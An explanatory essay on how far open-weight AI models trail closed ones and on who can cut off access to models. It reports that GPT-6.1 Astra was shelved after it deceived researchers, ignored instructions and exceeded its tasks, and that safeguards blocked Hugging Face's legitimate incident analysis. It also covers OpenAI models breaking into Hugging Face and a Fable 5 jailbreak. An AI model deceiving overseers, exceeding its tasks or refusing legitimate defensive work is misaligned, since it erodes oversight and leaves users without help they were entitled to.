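Benchmarks with public questions probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train on a published test by accident or concentrate on the skills that well-known tests reward. Closed companies can do this too, so the wider gap on private benchmarks suggests only that it helps open-weight developers more. The gap may instead arise because the private benchmarks cover skills at which closed models are stronger.

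The effect of subject area on the gap is less predictable. Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity than in general ability, while CAISI found a smaller one. They tested different models with different questions, and one strong closed model can immediately change either figure when it is released.

Researchers also use different release dates to measure the lag. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Measured to the API release, the model was 52 days behind instead of 64. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi). Anyone who wants their own copy of a model has to wait for the weights, so the later date is the relevant one for them.

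Old tests also can't show which of two models is better once both answer nearly every question correctly. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore compared models within each period, giving the best result on each benchmark a score of 100. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. Open-weight models have caught up before, then fallen behind again when companies released new closed models.

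Closed models also keep a clear lead in some kinds of work, which an average hides. Mozilla found K3 level with or ahead of closed models at building web pages, but 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 in a comparison of professional work. A lead of that size means winning about 63% of the time. In another test, of finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A landlord whose agents read thousands of leases would pay for that difference, but a tenant with one lease wouldn't notice it.

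Lower prices make up for some of the delay. On tasks that both models could always solve, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once an ability reaches open-weight models, people can use far more of it for the same money.

A gap of several months is therefore small enough to limit what companies can charge for most work. In cybersecurity, AISI regards the same gap as useful, because defenders can prepare before attackers get models without safeguards. But an attacker doesn't always need the best model. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

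Broad access to closed products may also widen the gap. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by continually training their models on users' feedback. A company that publishes weights doesn't see what people do with their private copies. OpenAI can learn from the reactions of more than a billion people, so each new user could strengthen its position against the open-weight developers that are supposed to limit its power.

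### What the companies keep inside

All these comparisons begin on the day a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone using an open-weight model therefore trails the companies by

*time from internal use to public release + time from release to an open-weight match*

Outsiders can usually measure only the second part of the delay, but OpenAI's olympiad result of July 2025 came from an unreleased model, so they can estimate the total delay for one skill. In late November, about four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six problems from the same competition. This is probably close to the shortest delay to expect, because DeepSeek built that model for mathematics, and the problems and their solutions had been public since the summer.

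In May 2026 another internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Anyone could then read the result and build on it, but mathematicians outside OpenAI couldn't give the model their own problems, and OpenAI had chosen which problem to announce.

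On November 30, Anthropic similarly published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to keep data safe even from quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A computer can check the proofs, so specialists could test them without access to the model and without relying on Anthropic's account of what the model did. Anthropic didn't say in the papers how long it had been using the model.

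Companies sometimes warn the public about a model before they sell it. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met its threshold for critical cyber capability, and customers got the model later that month. The announcement gave officials and security teams some notice, although OpenAI's staff had already been testing the model long enough to publish an earlier assessment. The public has good reason to want such tests, which take time.

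Caution can lengthen a company's private lead if the company delays only a model's release and keeps using the model for its own research. Slowing development too gives others a chance to catch up. In August OpenAI said it was slowing both development and release because of concerns about security and alignment, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*.

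### The restricted cryptographic findings

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. Both companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries.

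Anthropic and OpenAI did not say which systems are affected by the encryption weaknesses their models found. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that their statement names no algorithm, and described the knowledge as "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. It also reported that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile two official warnings of December 2. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

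The companies had a strong reason for secrecy. Banks, hospitals and governments will need months or years to replace their cryptography, and publishing the method of attack could let criminals read their data in the meantime. The US standards agency has already published newer cryptography that doesn't share these weaknesses, and the NSA has advised everyone to adopt it. A hospital can follow that advice without knowing exactly what the models found.

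But the hospital has less information than OpenAI and Anthropic when deciding how urgently to act. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Other organisations can see that the companies are in a hurry and copy them, but they can't check whether a particular system needs attention this month or next year.

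The public also won't get this ability when the models go on sale, because the companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Time alone won't close a deliberate gap like this. The companies have good reasons here, but a company could use the same methods to keep any other valuable skill for itself. Customers would find it hard to tell whether a model lacked the skill or had been trained to refuse.

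Some evidence suggests that secrets like this won't last. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months. In their statement, they acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, the companies have a head start of uncertain length. It may be long enough to protect important systems, but someone with worse intentions could use that time to read other people's messages.

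### What a lead of a few months is worth

For most everyday uses, a lag of a few months makes little difference. A tenant can write a good letter with last summer's model. A lead matters more when a single success is decisive, as finding a cryptographic weakness may be, or when the company ahead can use its model to extend its lead.

Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do a growing share of AI research, and in September Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an AI "research intern", as Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reported. Suppose a future model lets its maker do research four times as fast, and everyone else gets an equally good model three months later. During those three months, the maker makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Once the others have the model they speed up too, so they stay three months behind. But each month now contains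 four times as much progress:

*3 months × 4 = 12 months of progress at the old pace*

Raschka's method would still put the gap at three months, even though the leader's advantage in ability would have quadrupled. If the maker kept the model private and nobody else built one, its advantage would grow by another three months' worth of progress every month. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that exclusive access to very capable AI could help a small group seize power. The group wouldn't need to stay ahead for long, because once it controlled the government it could stop others from catching up.

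Other researchers doubt that AI will speed up research so much. Developers have to test their ideas by training models, and an experiment that needs a month on 10,000 chips takes a month however quickly someone thought of it. Suppose researchers spend 40% of a project thinking and writing code, and 60% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

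*1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.6*

The three-month gap would then represent less than five months of progress at the old pace. (These percentages are invented, and AI might also find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.)

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be gradual, because AI's effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it. A company with a highly capable private model would still need customers, permits, factories and staff to turn most of its ideas into power over anyone. Software is an exception, because a company can use a better program or exploit a security flaw within hours.

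Followers can also move faster than leaders. They know that a goal is achievable, and they can hire people who have worked on it and learn from published papers and the leader's products. Moonshot had far less compute than its American rivals, but its K3 model caught up with models that people could already use. This is good evidence against a permanent lead, although Moonshot would have had less to learn from a model that had not been released.

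Slow experiments ease worries about the speed of AI progress more than worries about the power of AI companies. If chips limit how fast research can go, the companies with the most chips can run the most experiments and stay ahead, even when everyone else has a copy of their latest model.

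## Who can take access away

A model a few months behind the frontier helps people only while they can keep using it. On June 12, 2026, a US government order cut off Anthropic's customers from the company's two newest models within hours. OpenAI can also limit or end access to its own models. How well access restrains AI companies depends partly on how easily a company or a government can withdraw it.

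### What OpenAI's terms allow

OpenAI can limit access through its terms of use, as well as by closing accounts and retiring models. Its terms for individuals forbid customers to reverse engineer its models, collect answers automatically, or get around its usage limits and safeguards. The company has ordinary reasons for these rules, since thieves and spammers do all of these things, but people who investigate the company may need to do them too. A journalist who tested ChatGPT for bias by having a program ask it 10,000 political questions would break the rules. The journalist could pay to use the API instead, but would then test a somewhat different product from the one most voters use.

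OpenAI bans customers from using its outputs to build competing models, which affects those who might otherwise become rivals. Its May 2025 agreement with businesses makes an exception that lets a customer train models for uses such as sorting its own documents, but not a rival chatbot.

AI companies have cut customers off for competitive reasons. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Two months later it cut off OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken terms of service much like OpenAI's own. OpenAI had plenty of other models to use, but Windsurf's customers had to find another route to Claude or change models because of a deal they had no part in, which later fell through.

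OpenAI also chooses where it does business. In July 2024 it began to block API traffic from China and other places that weren't on its list of supported countries. OpenAI isn't solely responsible for the gaps, since American sanctions account for some of them and China's government also blocks ChatGPT. Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", but a programmer in Shanghai could get one only if OpenAI and the American and Chinese governments allowed it.

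### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also protect people by withholding a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Those faults are especially worrying in a model that people would leave to work alone.

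Few people would want a law that forced OpenAI to release such a model. The decision left OpenAI without a flagship product when it needed sales, and no customer lost anything they had already built, though some had when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But the public had to rely on OpenAI to run the right tests and act on the results. Executives more worried about a competitor might have released the model despite the same results.

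### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Fable, the public version, had strict safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

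The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular program and repair its flaws, and that the few flaws found this way were minor and already known. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right, because the government had given its evidence verbally and its letter contained no details.

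The legal basis was also uncertain. The government hadn't published it, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Commerce probably relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has exported anything. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export rules to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

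The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued on June 23, according to War on the Rocks. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, after 19 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Mythos 5 came back only for about 100 vetted American institutions, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). The government and Anthropic settled the matter in private letters and published no standard that another company could follow.

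Maldonado adds that British lawmakers pointed to hospitals, companies and researchers that had been using Fable when it became unavailable. Careful buyers will now pay for a second supplier or keep the best American models out of critical work. That makes them less dependent on any one company, but small organisations are least able to afford it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected the government to limit the number of partners and approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

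OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and developers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told staff much the same in a memo. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

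OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but it made the public wait about two weeks because the government asked. The delay did most people no harm, but OpenAI agreed to it just after seeing what could happen to a company that came into conflict with the government over a model.

### A check on companies, or a new power for the state

In June an elected government made two leading AI companies act against their wishes, much faster than any boycott could have. This should somewhat reassure anyone who thinks these companies answer to nobody. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, though under a transparent process set out in law.

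The public had no more say in these decisions than in OpenAI's own. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority. By June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was calling the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) observed that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with other governments.

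In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee the best models before an election while the Democrats have to wait. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

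The government's relations with Anthropic still gave people reason to be suspicious. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. If officials apply a safety rule only to a company they are quarrelling with, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the rule is a punishment.

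Italy handled an earlier case more openly. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published its order and then a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service after about four weeks. Italians lost access for longer than Fable's users did, but OpenAI knew what it had to change and anyone could judge whether the demands were fair.

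The American interventions checked two companies and gave the executive branch a power that Congress had never clearly granted. They can serve as a lasting public check only if courts and legislators can also restrain the officials who use that power.

Anthropic ran Fable on servers that it could switch off, so the government needed only to send it a letter to cut off access. More users would not have prevented this, because they would all have depended on Anthropic, but downloaded copies would have kept working.

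People outside the United States have even less protection, since they can't vote for the officials who may cut them off. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls but kept the power to withdraw access. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, describes an earlier case in which Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost access to email hosted by Microsoft after the United States sanctioned him. The European Commission now proposes that government agencies use services better protected from foreign interference for their most sensitive work, and in some cases replace foreign suppliers with European ones. Chavez doubts that this will make Europe independent, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models.

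### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the models had done. It first tried using leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

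Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This let the company finish in hours work that would usually have taken days, and none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log left its systems.

Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests so that it could measure their capabilities. It therefore had more capable help with hacking than Hugging Face could get for its defence. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so OpenAI's may not have been among them. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security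 teams access to its models' cyber abilities.

The incident shows that safeguards can stop an honest user in an emergency, and that a private copy of a model can solve the problem even if better models exist. Hugging Face kept its accounts but lost the ability to do one kind of work when it most needed to. A notice period or an appeal lasting several days would have been little help.

One case can't establish how often this happens, but Hugging Face isn't alone. SC Media quotes a security specialist who still uses an older Claude model because the safeguards on newer ones increasingly block legitimate work. But criminals can use GLM-5.2 as freely as defenders can, and the incident doesn't show which side gains more. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an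 attack, which is easier for a company with many AI engineers than for a small hospital.

Hugging Face might also have solved the problem by joining OpenAI's programme earlier, but its defence would then have depended on applying before it knew it needed help and on OpenAI accepting the application.

### Why revocable access helps to stop misuse

AI companies have a strong reason to keep the power to cut people off. Anthropic thinks no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep each jailbreak narrow or hard to find, and it watches for successful ones and shuts them down. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate. These measures would not work on a downloaded copy of the model.

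This justifies letting somebody revoke access, but not letting a company do so without explanation or independent review. Dangerous users are rare, so even a very accurate system for finding them will mostly catch other people. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning a serious attack. OpenAI's software detects 90% of these 1,200 people, or 1,080, and wrongly flags one honest user in 100,000, or about 12,000. The share of flagged users who have done nothing wrong is then

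*12,000 ÷ (12,000 + 1,080) ≈ 92%*

(The error rates and the share of attackers are invented.) Suspending 12,000 innocent people's accounts for a day might be worthwhile if it stopped a thousand attackers. Closing those accounts for good would be much harder to defend, especially if some of their owners had built businesses on ChatGPT.

### Proposals for guaranteed access

Most of the proposals that followed the Fable order would protect AI companies from the government. Maldonado wants officials to give written notice, let the company respond and fix the problem, set deadlines and provide an appeal. Officials would first tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence. If it failed to fix the flaw, they could restrict one dangerous ability before considering a complete shutdown. They would also have to show that people couldn't already get the same ability from an open-weight or foreign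 model. Conner would add court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation because a later administration could easily undo executive measures.

Some members of Congress want to give the government an explicit power to shut models down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face incident. Such a power needn't conflict with the demand for limits, because one law could both grant it and restrict its use.

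Chavez proposes similar protection for American allies. Washington could cut them off only for specified reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing weights, and would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem. AI systems that support essential services, such as health care, would keep running even during a full cutoff. Chavez cites GPS as a precedent. The United States used to degrade the signal available to civilians, stopped in 2000, and decided in 2007 to build its future satellites without that ability. A later president can break a promise more easily than restore a feature that the satellites lack. Publishing a model's weights gives a similar guarantee of continued access to all users, including criminals.

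None of these measures would protect a customer from an AI company. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a main API model, and legislators could make such notice a legal duty. They could also borrow from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to explain why they have suspended someone and lets users take the dispute to an independent body. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith, and that researchers who lose their accounts be able to appeal to someone other than the company they were studying.

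A stronger option would be to treat AI companies as common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone on fair and equal terms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, recommends non-discrimination rules of this kind, along with publicly provided alternatives. Such a duty might have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf over a rumoured takeover.

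A duty to serve customers could still allow safety conditions. American freight railways have to carry hazardous chemicals such as chlorine, which they would rather refuse, but shippers must follow government safety rules. A similar duty could require an AI company to accept any customer who met published conditions. But it would do little to determine which model the customer got, and OpenAI might satisfy it by offering everyone its smallest model.

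Public compute would let people use AI without a company's permission. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Switzerland went further in September 2025, when two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a model they had trained on a public supercomputer, with its weights, training data and code. Apertus was much weaker than the leading closed models, so it was a poor substitute for them in difficult work. A state could also cut off people who rely on its computers, so a public cluster would need rules on notice and appeals, just as a private company does.
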